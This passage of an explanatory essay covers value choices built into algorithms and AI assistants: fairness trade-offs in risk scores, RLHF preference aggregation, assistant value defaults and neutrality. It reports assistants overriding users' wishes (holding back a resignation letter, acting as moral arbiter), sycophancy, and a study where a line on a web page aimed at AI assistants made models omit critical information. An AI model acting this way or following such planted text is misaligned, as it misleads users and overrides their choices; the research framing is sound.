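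Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were correct and that, given the pattern Northpointe defended, a difference of the kind ProPublica found was unavoidable. The argument uses three rates. Precision is the proportion of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend. The detection rate is the proportion of reoffenders whom the program flags. The false-positive rate is the proportion of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

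Suppose a program has a precision of 75% and a detection rate of 60% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group 1, half the people will reoffend, and in group 2, a quarter will.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 150 |
| Everyone flagged, at 75% precision | 400 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 | 50 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 750 |
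| False-positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

Someone who would never reoffend is three times as likely to get a high-risk flag in group 1 as in group 2, although the program does not treat the groups differently on either of the other measures. In general, if *p* is the proportion of the group who reoffend, known as the base rate, then

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate.

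If precision and detection are the same in both groups but the base rate, *p*, is different, the false-positive rates must differ. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

A designer can decide which of the three rates will differ between the groups. Lowering group 1's false-positive rate to 6.7% while keeping precision at 75% would mean detecting only 20% of that group's reoffenders instead of 60%. Raising group 2's false-positive rate to 20% at the same precision is impossible, because the program would have to detect 180% of that group's reoffenders. The designer could instead keep the detection rate at 60% and accept a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups. The program would then flag 150 reoffenders and 150 others in group 2, so its flags would be right 75% of the time in group 1 but only 50%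 of the time in group 2.

Chouldechova thinks that letting precision differ between groups may sometimes be the best option, at least where a high score brings a harsher penalty. For COMPAS, equalising the false-positive rates at the precision observed for White defendants would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Allowing even a small difference in precision made a considerably wider range of error rates possible.

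Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for programs that give probabilities instead of flags. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
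- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the program predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* the average score of everyone else, which balance requires to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate. With base rates of 50% and 25%, this gives

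0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and 0.25*x* + 0.75*y* = 0.25.

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so every reoffender gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. The same is true for any two different base rates. Satisfying the conditions only approximately does not help much either, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

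These proofs don't show which measure a designer should use. A judge who wants to know what a flag means has reason to care about precision, while a defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the false-positive rate. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A designer could also sensibly choose a different measure for care management than for bail, because in care management a false positive only gives a patient some unnecessary attention, and the serious harm falls on the sick patients whom the program misses.

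Part of the conflict may come from the data, though. Court records show only the reoffenders whom the authorities caught, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the true base rates may be closer than the recorded 51% and 39%, and the measures would conflict less. A designer should find out how much of the gap comes from policing before treating it as a dilemma about values.

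### Choosing how to combine preferences

Developers of chat assistants often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two answers to a question at a time and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to build a reward model, which scores each answer, and they train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. When the people disagree, the scores have to combine their preferences somehow.

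The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that people choose answer *a* over answer *b* with probability e^*u*(*a*)/(e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)), where *u* is the score. Equal scores give an even split, and a larger gap makes people more likely to choose the higher-scoring answer. The model treats the comparisons as if everyone shared the same scores and sometimes chose inconsistently. If *a* wins 60% of the time, the model does not distinguish a slight preference that everybody shares from a firm disagreement in which 60 people out of 100 prefer *a* and 40 prefer *b*.

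In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when people disagree, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their total points. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last.

Suppose 100 people rank three answers. Sixty rank them A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. If a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place none, A gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, B gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, and C gets 40. B wins, although a majority think A is best and A would beat either of the others by 60 votes to 40.

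The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until each answer's expected number of wins under the model matches its actual number, so an answer with more wins ends up with a higher score. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. B wins only 40% against A but all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%. B therefore gets the higher score, and the fitted model implies that people choose B over A about 58% of the time, when they actually choose A 60% of the time.

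The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. The developer also controls much else, including which answers are compared, and A would have won if the developer had left out C.

B may well be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda as favouring consensus candidates, and argues that training methods of this kind are not value-neutral, because each implies some rule for making collective decisions. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a way of answering that no alternative would beat in direct comparisons. With the same 100 people, it would choose A. A developer who switched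 methods for purely technical reasons might therefore replace a compromise with the majority's favourite without intending to.

Some developers leave out the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this method has the same problem because it too lacks a theory of whose preferences count.

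Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose mentioning it annoys each of 80 richer students by one unit and benefits each of 20 poorer students by ten units. The group would gain 200 − 80 = 120 units overall, but 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has. They don't conclude that strong preferences should always get more weight, since that could give power to people with extreme views.

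The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If 21 of the 60 people who prefer A falsely put B last, B's total falls from 140 to 119 and A wins with 120. A paid rater may have little reason to do this, but a company or political group that wanted to influence an assistant might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model give a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tried this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Using the low end of each answer's range reduced this to 13.4%, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions. The ranges revealed the conflict between the two standards, but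 the researchers still had to choose to use the low end, and an assistant trained to always do so may refuse reasonable requests.

### Showing the trade-offs: liver allocation

A designer who can predict the results of different settings can publish those results and let somebody else choose. Wang cites research by Bertsimas and colleagues on donated livers in the United States. Offering livers nationwide gives the sickest patients a better chance of getting one and reduces differences between regions, but it also means longer journeys, during which the organs deteriorate.

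One possible rule for allocating livers ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Suppose a patient with an urgency score of 35 is 500 miles away, and a patient with a score of 30 is at the donor hospital. The liver goes to the sicker patient if the penalty is below one point per 100 miles, and to the nearer patient if it is above. The penalty plays the same role as *w* in the housing scheme, and once someone sets it, the program ranks every patient automatically.

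Bertsimas and colleagues used historical records to simulate hundreds of versions of such rules. For each, they estimated total deaths, how much access varied between regions, how far livers travelled and how sick the recipients were. They discarded every version outside the Pareto set, plotted the trade-offs among the rest, and left the choice to policymakers.

A self-driving car typically chooses its path by combining safety, comfort, progress and other goals into one weighted score. According to Wang, engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk. A cyclist whom the car passes is subject to those weights but has no way to learn what they are.

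The liver charts don't completely remove the designers' influence. The researchers chose what to measure, so a policymaker who cares about differences between rich and poor patients would need another chart. The policymakers also may not represent the patients. But an omission from a published chart is much easier to challenge than a number hidden in a program. A hospital could use Obermeyer and colleagues' three targets in the same way, because a board that saw 14.1%, 21.0% and 26.7% side by side could no longer treat the choice of target as a technical detail.

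### Whether human deciders are any better

People have hidden defaults too, such as the unspoken cut-offs of New York's bail judges. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their impossibility theorem holds whether risk scores come from an algorithm or from human decision-makers. Chouldechova warns against abandoning risk instruments over bad publicity, since they tend to be more accurate than professional judgement.

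Having doctors in the process also did little to correct the hospital program. They saw information from patients' records as well as the scores, and 19.2% of the patients who finally enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients in each score band with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. Other things also affected enrolment, such as which practice a patient attended, so the doctors may not have been entirely responsible.

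A program's defaults are in some ways easier to find and correct than a doctor's. Obermeyer and colleagues could run the same patients through programs with three different targets, but nobody can make a doctor repeat ten years of decisions with a different idea of need. The manufacturer could also change one target for every customer, while changing the habits of thousands of doctors would take years. This advantage depends on being able to see a program's inputs, outputs and target together. The researchers had that access, but it is unusual, and most widely used algorithms are proprietary.

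The case for worrying more about programs rests on their scale and uniformity. According to *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*, a single biased algorithm influences the chronic care of more than 70 million Americans, which is more people than any one doctor's prejudices reach. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that wider deployment makes conflicts of values worse, because a system then affects more groups with different interests, and those with the least power are often least able to correct it. The argument is conceptual, and LaCroix doesn't measure the effect. But a trade-off that most people in one town would accept will plausibly meet more disagreement when it applies to a whole country.

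Uniformity has benefits, since it is unfair for a defendant's freedom to depend on which judge is sitting. But it also removes the chance that one decider will catch what another missed. Suppose each of five hospitals has a 20% chance of overlooking a patient's need. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same program with the same records, the chance is 20%. Doctors share training and prejudices, so if they made the decisions, the chance would be higher than 1 in 3,000, though probably still well below 20%.

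Applicants like B may now do badly under one council's housing scheme and well under another's. If one firm supplied the software to every English council, with waiting time set at six points a year, and no council changed the setting, applicants like A would rank above applicants like B throughout England. That would be a national housing policy Parliament had never debated.

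## Value defaults in AI assistants and the search for neutrality

A council that buys housing software knows it is buying a way to rank people. Someone who asks an AI assistant to add a tip to a restaurant bill probably doesn't expect it to make a value judgement. But if they don't say how much, the assistant has to apply a value default, as it does for everyone who leaves the amount open.

### Requests that mention no values

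Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, tested how language models make choices when the instructions do not say what should matter. They devised 30 everyday tasks of this kind, including choosing a flight, editing an email and dividing students into study groups. In August and September 2024, they ran every task 100 times on each of six models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, and paid 100 American crowdworkers to do the same tasks. All six models differed significantly from the crowdworkers on 21 of the 30 tasks. At least some of the models differed from one another on 27 tasks, and there were often differences between older and newer models from the same company.

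One task was to buy a fruit basket, either from a farmers' market for $50 or from a chain store for $45. The crowdworkers chose the farmers' market 76% of the time. Anthropic's Claude always chose it, while the other five models each chose it in at most 5% of runs. A shopper who expressed no preference would therefore have supported local growers if they used Claude, but would almost always have saved $5 if they used one of the other models.

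In the tipping task, people tipped 19.1% on average, close to the American norm of 20%. The average was 9.0% for GPT-3.5, 13.1% for GPT-4o and 18.9% for Google's Gemini. A low default means less money for the waiter, who has no say in which assistant the customer uses. When the researchers specified that the restaurant was in the United States, the tips rose slightly but stayed well below 20%. When they specified Japan, where tipping can be rude, the tips fell only slightly.

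Another task was to make an email more professional. The email's signature included a quotation from the Quran, which people kept 46% of the time. Gemini always removed it, and four models always or almost always kept it. Claude kept it in 27% of runs, and its behaviour changed sharply when the quotation came from a different religion.

Arunasalam and colleagues think an assistant should follow the values of the particular person it is helping rather than match what people do on average. The fruit basket example shows why. An assistant that chose the farmers' market at random in 76% of runs would match the overall split in people's choices, but it would make the choice a given user wanted only 0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 64% of the time. Always choosing the market would raise that to 76%, but would fail everybody who wanted the cheaper basket. In the researchers' tests, however, the models rarely asked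 users what their values were.

The crowdworkers were spending imaginary money, and some may have guessed that the study was about ethics, so they may be less generous in real shops. The models' choices also changed substantially when the researchers reordered the options, so some of these defaults may come from a tendency to pick options in a certain position rather than from anything like a preference for local growers. This distinction matters for explaining the models' choices, but it doesn't change what the shopper receives.

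### Audits of newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in that study. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Kera Health Platforms, audited successive versions from six model families and compared 23 models with 1,649 Americans. Each of its ten scenarios set two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, after a bad day at work, a user with little in savings and no other job asks for a resignation letter, effective immediately. An assistant gets a point for autonomy if it just writes the letter, or for helpfulness if it first takes the user through their savings, health insurance and job prospects.

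Among the participants, 32.6% put safety first, 22.6% honesty, 19.2% autonomy, 18.1% helpfulness and 7.6% equity. Nine of the models put safety first, seven honesty and seven equity. No model put autonomy or helpfulness first, although about 37% of the participants did.

Autonomy had also become rarer in newer models. In the two low-stakes scenarios, the resignation letter and a request for satire, people chose autonomy 54% of the time. The oldest GPT model in the audit chose it in 7 of 30 trials and the newest in none of 42. Gemini fell from 10 of 35 to none of 39, and DeepSeek from 18 of 27 to 1 of 35. Claude and xAI's Grok changed little. Safety training could explain why a model refuses to defer to users on dangerous requests, but it is a poor reason to hold back a resignation letter.

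These counts are more informative than the overall scores that Mitic and colleagues calculate. A model's score for a value is the share of its consistent choices that favoured that value. Each value appears in only four of the ten scenarios, so a model that always answered consistently and chose safety whenever it could would score just 0.4 for safety. The highest safety score was 0.394, so one model probably chose safety nearly every time it could. The researchers instead interpret the score as evidence that no model gives safety majority weight. Their labels are also debatable. Someone who has asked for a letter may well think that writing it is the helpful choice, so the way the researchers named the options may partly explain why no model put helpfulness first.

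### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied which values come up when people use an assistant for their own purposes, which tests with two options can't show. They took a sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025, kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended on more than facts, and used Claude models to label the values in them. They found 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Others were typical of particular subjects, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in answers to questions about controversial events.

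Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of these conversations, redirected them towards another perspective in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. It was more likely to state its values openly when resisting or redirecting. A user is therefore most likely to notice a value when Claude disagrees, although values also affect the advice when Claude is supportive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who complains that their job doesn't suit them. Claude might suggest reshaping the role, which favours personal agency, or using it to build new skills, which favours professional growth. Either suggestion seems sensible, and the user may not realise that Claude could have made the other.

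Lists of values don't reveal trade-offs. Clarity and thoroughness were both among Claude's five most common values, but the figures don't show how much thoroughness Claude gives up to keep an answer clear. The researchers worked for Claude's developer. They also used Claude to label its own conversations, which they acknowledge may have made it more likely to find helpfulness. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time, which is good evidence for the values Claude identified but weaker evidence that it didn't miss others.

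*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which users asked an assistant whether their choices about spending, dating, careers and drug use were all right. The assistant acted as a moral arbiter, telling them what they "should" and "must" do without bringing them back to what they themselves cared about. The users accepted its verdicts and often adopted its standards as their own.

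### Whether assistants change their users' opinions

Defaults matter more when they change what people believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues report an early experiment on this effect. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others got suggestions from a model set up to favour or oppose social media. Participants with a favourable model were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good.

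The effect on opinions in a later survey was smaller. Of those who had used the favourable model, 45% agreed that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The effect size *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary, was 0.22 for the favourable model and 0.19 for the critical one. Most researchers would call both effects small. Even among people whose views the model contradicted, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

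A larger study, published in March 2026, had similar results for more serious questions, including whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants who wrote with a biased assistant, including those who accepted none of its suggestions, moved almost half a point towards its position on a 1-to-5 scale. The abstract of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* adds that the suggestions had less influence when people read them as ordinary text, so part of the effect came from writing with the assistant.

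In both experiments, the researchers made the assistants biased on purpose. It is less clear how much the ordinary slant of a commercial product changes opinions, though that slant does seem to exist. *IssueBench* (2025), which tests models with about 2.5 million requests for writing help, found that on a subset of 20 political issues, all the models it tested were closer to the opinions of Democratic than Republican voters. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), a model meant to be the neutral comparison moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on some topics. The model may have been slanted, or people may have known little about those topics and changed their opinions because they learned more.

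Evidence is mixed on whether warnings can protect people from being swayed by biased assistants. Warnings made no difference in the 2026 writing study, whether they came before or after the exposure. But Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that they helped in conversations. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to argue people out of their political views. A short warning that chatbots can be set up to persuade, and may be selective with information, cut the change in people's views by about 48%. It had no significant effect on their general trust in AI. In the second experiment, a warning that revealed which side the chatbot would argue for worked no better than the general one.

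The two studies may disagree because the tasks were different. Someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can argue back, but an autocompleted sentence becomes part of their own essay. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. In its experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT tried to correct economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest version of this warning reduced the average change of view by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 on a 0-to-4 scale, and participants who read it argued more.

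That experiment also shows a drawback of warnings. ChatGPT was defending the view with more expert support, so the warning made people less likely to give up a probable mistake. Users who distrust an assistant's values may also reject its factual claims.

### Four meanings of neutrality

A developer could try to make an assistant neutral instead of warning people about its values, but neutrality can mean several things. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the death penalty should be illegal.

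An assistant could refuse to discuss a contested question such as the death penalty. This avoids persuading anybody, but it doesn't help a user who has to vote on the question, so refusing puts avoiding influence above helping people think. The developer also has to decide which questions are too contested to answer. An assistant that won't discuss the death penalty but readily condemns slavery relies on a value judgement, shared by nearly everyone, that the first question is open and the second is closed.

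The assistant could instead present a balanced account, but it would have to decide which positions deserve inclusion. One answer might give the cases for keeping and abolishing the death penalty. Another might add the view that it is acceptable only for terrorism, or only when guilt is beyond any doubt. Giving each position equal space treats them as equally worth hearing, while dividing the space by popularity or expert support applies a different standard. Some arguments also depend on facts, such as whether executions deter murder. If the evidence favoured one answer, giving both equal space would misrepresent the evidence.

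An assistant that mirrored its users would give opponents of the death penalty the case against it and supporters the case for it. This respects people's existing views, but it assumes they want those views confirmed, and someone who asks may be having doubts. Huang and colleagues found that Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of the interactions in which it was supportive. They leave open whether this was appropriate or sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

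Finally, the assistant could give the majority's answer. This assumes that a majority has the authority to settle the question, and someone still has to choose which population to count. Suppose 55% of people in one country support the death penalty and 40% do in a neighbouring country of the same size. An assistant that followed national majorities would give opposite answers in the two countries. If it pooled them, support would be 47.5%, and people in the first country would no longer get their own majority's answer. Talat and colleagues complained that Delphi counted votes on questions nobody had debated, and the same complaint would apply here.

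In 2025, Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no system can be completely neutral, because people's choices and viewpoints affect its training data, its design and how users interact with it. They think neutrality can still be a matter of degree, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They propose approximating it in ways that include refusing some requests, presenting several reasonable views, being open about biases, and having multiple systems with different leanings.

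Treating neutrality as a matter of degree is better than giving up on it or claiming to have achieved it. An assistant that gives both sides' best arguments on the death penalty is more neutral than one that argues only in favor, even though somebody chose which arguments to include. One practical test is whether people on each side would accept the assistant's description of their view. An answer could pass that test and still leave out a third position, so passing is evidence of fairness only to the people the developer thought to ask.

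### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

The United States government has made neutrality a condition for selling language models to its agencies. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets out two principles for these models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

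The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma that models should not favour. Someone who thinks a model should correct for the under-representation of some groups would regard a ban on doing so as itself an ideological choice. Supporters could reply that the order only governs what the government buys, and that an elected administration may decide this. That is a reasonable defence of the government's authority, much like the defence of a council's right to set *w*. But supporters who make it are defending the order as a legitimate choice of values, so they can no longer claim that the required models would have none.

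Truth-seeking is also open to interpretation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people who agree that AI should be truthful have conflicting ideas of what this means. The word "intentionally" creates another gap. Probably nobody at OpenAI decided that American waiters should get 9%, so a rule against intentional judgements would not cover that default.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 on how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models and obtain documents from the vendor, such as its rules on acceptable use. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters headline from that month saying that vendors must measure political bias.

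Any such measurement needs a neutral point. Suppose a test places the two main parties at 20 and 80 on a scale of opinion about taxes, and counts a model as neutral if it scores 50, halfway between them. If the second party then moves to 90, the halfway point becomes 55. A model that stayed at 50 would now count as biased towards the first party, even though the evidence about taxes had not changed. The midpoint may be a useful convention for a government that has to serve supporters of both parties, but it lets the parties decide what counts as neutral.

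### The developers' own documents

Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents about how their assistants should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people with very different politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. If a user asks for its view, it may politely decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. This restraint applies where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, but Claude should generally say so when the evidence is clear.

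OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the assistant should take an objective point of view by default, describing significant positions fairly and not trying to steer users towards an agenda of its own. On most moral questions it should give relevant context without taking a side, but it should answer plainly when a question concerns a clear moral wrong, such as slavery.

A user who asked about the death penalty would probably get much the same answer under either document, with arguments on both sides and no verdict. The documents differ mainly in how they treat the assistant's own opinion. Anthropic's allows Claude to have one and withhold it, as a judge might, while OpenAI's puts more emphasis on an objective standpoint. Anthropic's approach is arguably more candid, because it allows that training may have given the assistant leanings of its own. An objective standpoint is easier to explain to users,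 but it may not exist for questions about values.

Both companies choose balance over refusing, mirroring and following the majority, at least by default. They also have to decide which questions reasonable people disagree about, or which wrongs are clear. Publishing these decisions lets people criticise them, but the published default isn't always what a user gets. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes what OpenAI calls a "chain of command". The developer sets some rules that nobody else can override. A business that builds a product on the model can change other rules through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually can't see. The user's instructions rank below those of the developer and the business.

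### Disclosure, settings and public input

Publishing system prompts would reveal some of these defaults. Neumann and colleagues analysed 1,309 prompts from official releases and public collections, many of them leaked, and found instructions about values, safety, tone and the assistant's identity. The 109 people they surveyed overwhelmingly wanted more transparency. Most providers nevertheless keep their prompts confidential and instruct their models not to disclose them. One legitimate reason is that publication could help people get around safety rules.

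Prompts can also change quickly. In July 2025, after Grok had produced racist material, xAI edited its published prompt several times within a week. In one edit, xAI told Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. Because xAI publishes the prompt, outsiders could follow these changes and argue about them, but xAI still chose the new instruction, as it had chosen the old ones.

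Finding defaults that nobody wrote down, such as the 9% tip, would still take an audit, but audits can be cheap. Mitic and colleagues put the cost of their 420 trials at no more than about two dollars per model, so a developer could easily publish the results with each new release.

User settings go further, because they let someone other than the designer make the value judgement. A customer who sets the tip at 20% has replaced OpenAI's default with their own choice. The designer still decides which settings exist and what their defaults are, and the model may not follow the user's settings. *RobotValues* (2026), which tests models that plan the actions of household robots, found that the models had difficulty prioritizing a value when told to if it conflicted with their default preferences.

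A setting can also affect decisions that the user never meant it to cover. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions and varied only what the assistant remembered about the user. In one condition, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then recorded that the user preferred very short answers without warnings. Afterwards, 93% and 84% of their answers left out something critical to the decision, almost always without saying so. They also picked an option for the user in 80% and 95% of the choices that depended on values, but never did so with a neutral memory.

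In that experiment, a line on somebody else's web page was treated as the user's preference about length, and the models took that preference as permission to decide what to leave out. Neither the user nor the developer had chosen this. Cahyono found a partial remedy. Having the model list the essential points before it applied the user's profile restored more of the missing content in four of the five models.

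Even a setting that works perfectly reflects only the values of the person who uses it, though it can affect others. If a customer deliberately sets the tip at 9%, the assistant follows the customer's values, and the waiter gets $5.40 on a $60 bill.

Developers can use public input to take account of people other than the user. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. They invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution and trained a model on it. This model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and showed less social bias on a standard test.

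The participants' votes determined the content of that constitution, so the project transferred some power from the designer, but the organisers kept the rest. They asked only Americans, removed some proposals, and favoured statements with support across groups with different opinions. They also chose how to combine the votes, and, as the Borda example showed, another method can produce a different winner from the same ballots.

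Selecting principles for agreement also tends to leave out the trade-offs between them. Suppose 90% of the public agree that an assistant should protect people from harm, and 90% agree that it should respect their choices. Both principles go into the constitution, but they don't determine whether the assistant should write the resignation letter straight away. That will depend on the model's training, which the designer controls.

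The organisers could ask the public about the trade-off, as Mitic and colleagues in effect did. If a developer made autonomy the default in low-stakes cases because the study's participants favoured it, the default would have a kind of public mandate, though a narrow one, since 46% of the choices went the other way. Combining the public's default with a setting that individuals could change would serve more people than either alone. This would work for the resignation letter, where the choice mostly affects the person who makes it, but not for the flat that A and B both want, because they can't each have their own value of *w*.

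## Whether the right values can be inferred or discovered

A vote on *w* or a setting for tips only works if people can say what they want, and the designer still decides how to ask them. A system wouldn't need to ask if it could work out people's values from what they do, or discover what is right by reasoning. Its designer would then supply only a method for finding values.

### Inferring values from behaviour

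Inverse reinforcement learning is the main technique for inferring values from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward, a number rating how good each action is in each situation, and learns how to act. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts with a person's actions and searches for a reward that would explain them. Researchers usually assume that people choose what is best by their own standards, apart from random slips.

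But people also make systematic mistakes. Suppose a dieter eats cake every night. She might enjoy cake more than she minds gaining weight, or she might want to lose weight but give in because she is tired. An assistant that does her shopping should probably buy cake in the first case but not in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that nobody can separate such cases by observing behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns the reward into a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. It includes all of the person's skills, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. Several pairs fit the dieter:

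| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for no cake | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Eats cake |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Eats cake |
| Indifferent: eats cake whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Eats cake |
| Weak-willed: adds 2 to anything pleasant now | −0.5 | 0.5 | Eats cake |

Her friends would probably call her weak-willed. On that account, cake scores −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, which beats 0.5. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct the other three explanations for any behaviour. Any reward fits any policy, because there could always be a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

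Watching the dieter for longer doesn't reveal what she really wants. Suppose she asks her husband each morning not to buy cake, and each evening eats the cake he bought anyway. This fits the view her friends would take, that the morning request is her real wish. It fits equally well with a reward of 1 for asking in the morning and 1 for eating in the evening, which would make her perfectly rational both times. If she says "I wish I could stop", that is also behaviour, and somebody has to assume that she means it and is right about herself before using it as evidence of what she wants.

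An assistant that accepted the rational explanation would buy the cake. One that accepted the anti-rational explanation would hide it. Hiding the cake may seem sensible, but the same assistant would also hide her toothbrush, because under that explanation everything she does is a mistake. Without any assumption about the planner, an assistant can't even limit the damage very well. Suppose one choice has a value of 1 and the other −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. Choosing wrongly loses 2 compared with choosing well. Tossing a coin has an expected loss of 1, and no other method can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which the lowest loss that any method can guarantee is always at least half of the worst possible loss.

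### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this principle would pick out the right planner and reward. They measured the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of the dieter's behaviour is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that fit her also reproduce that behaviour when the planner is applied to the reward, so together they can't be much shorter than a million bits. The indifferent explanation adds only a brief instruction to the program, to ignore the reward, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious each one is.

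Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic explanation longer, but they don't prove it. Their evidence is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for one answer. Anyone who divides another person's behaviour into values and mistakes therefore adds information that partly reflects their own culture and history.

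Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, a result that doesn't depend on the previous argument. If a planner and reward fit the dieter's behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward, and reversing both takes only a few extra symbols. A designer could choose an unusual programming language in which the right explanation is very short, but would have to know the right explanation to choose that language.

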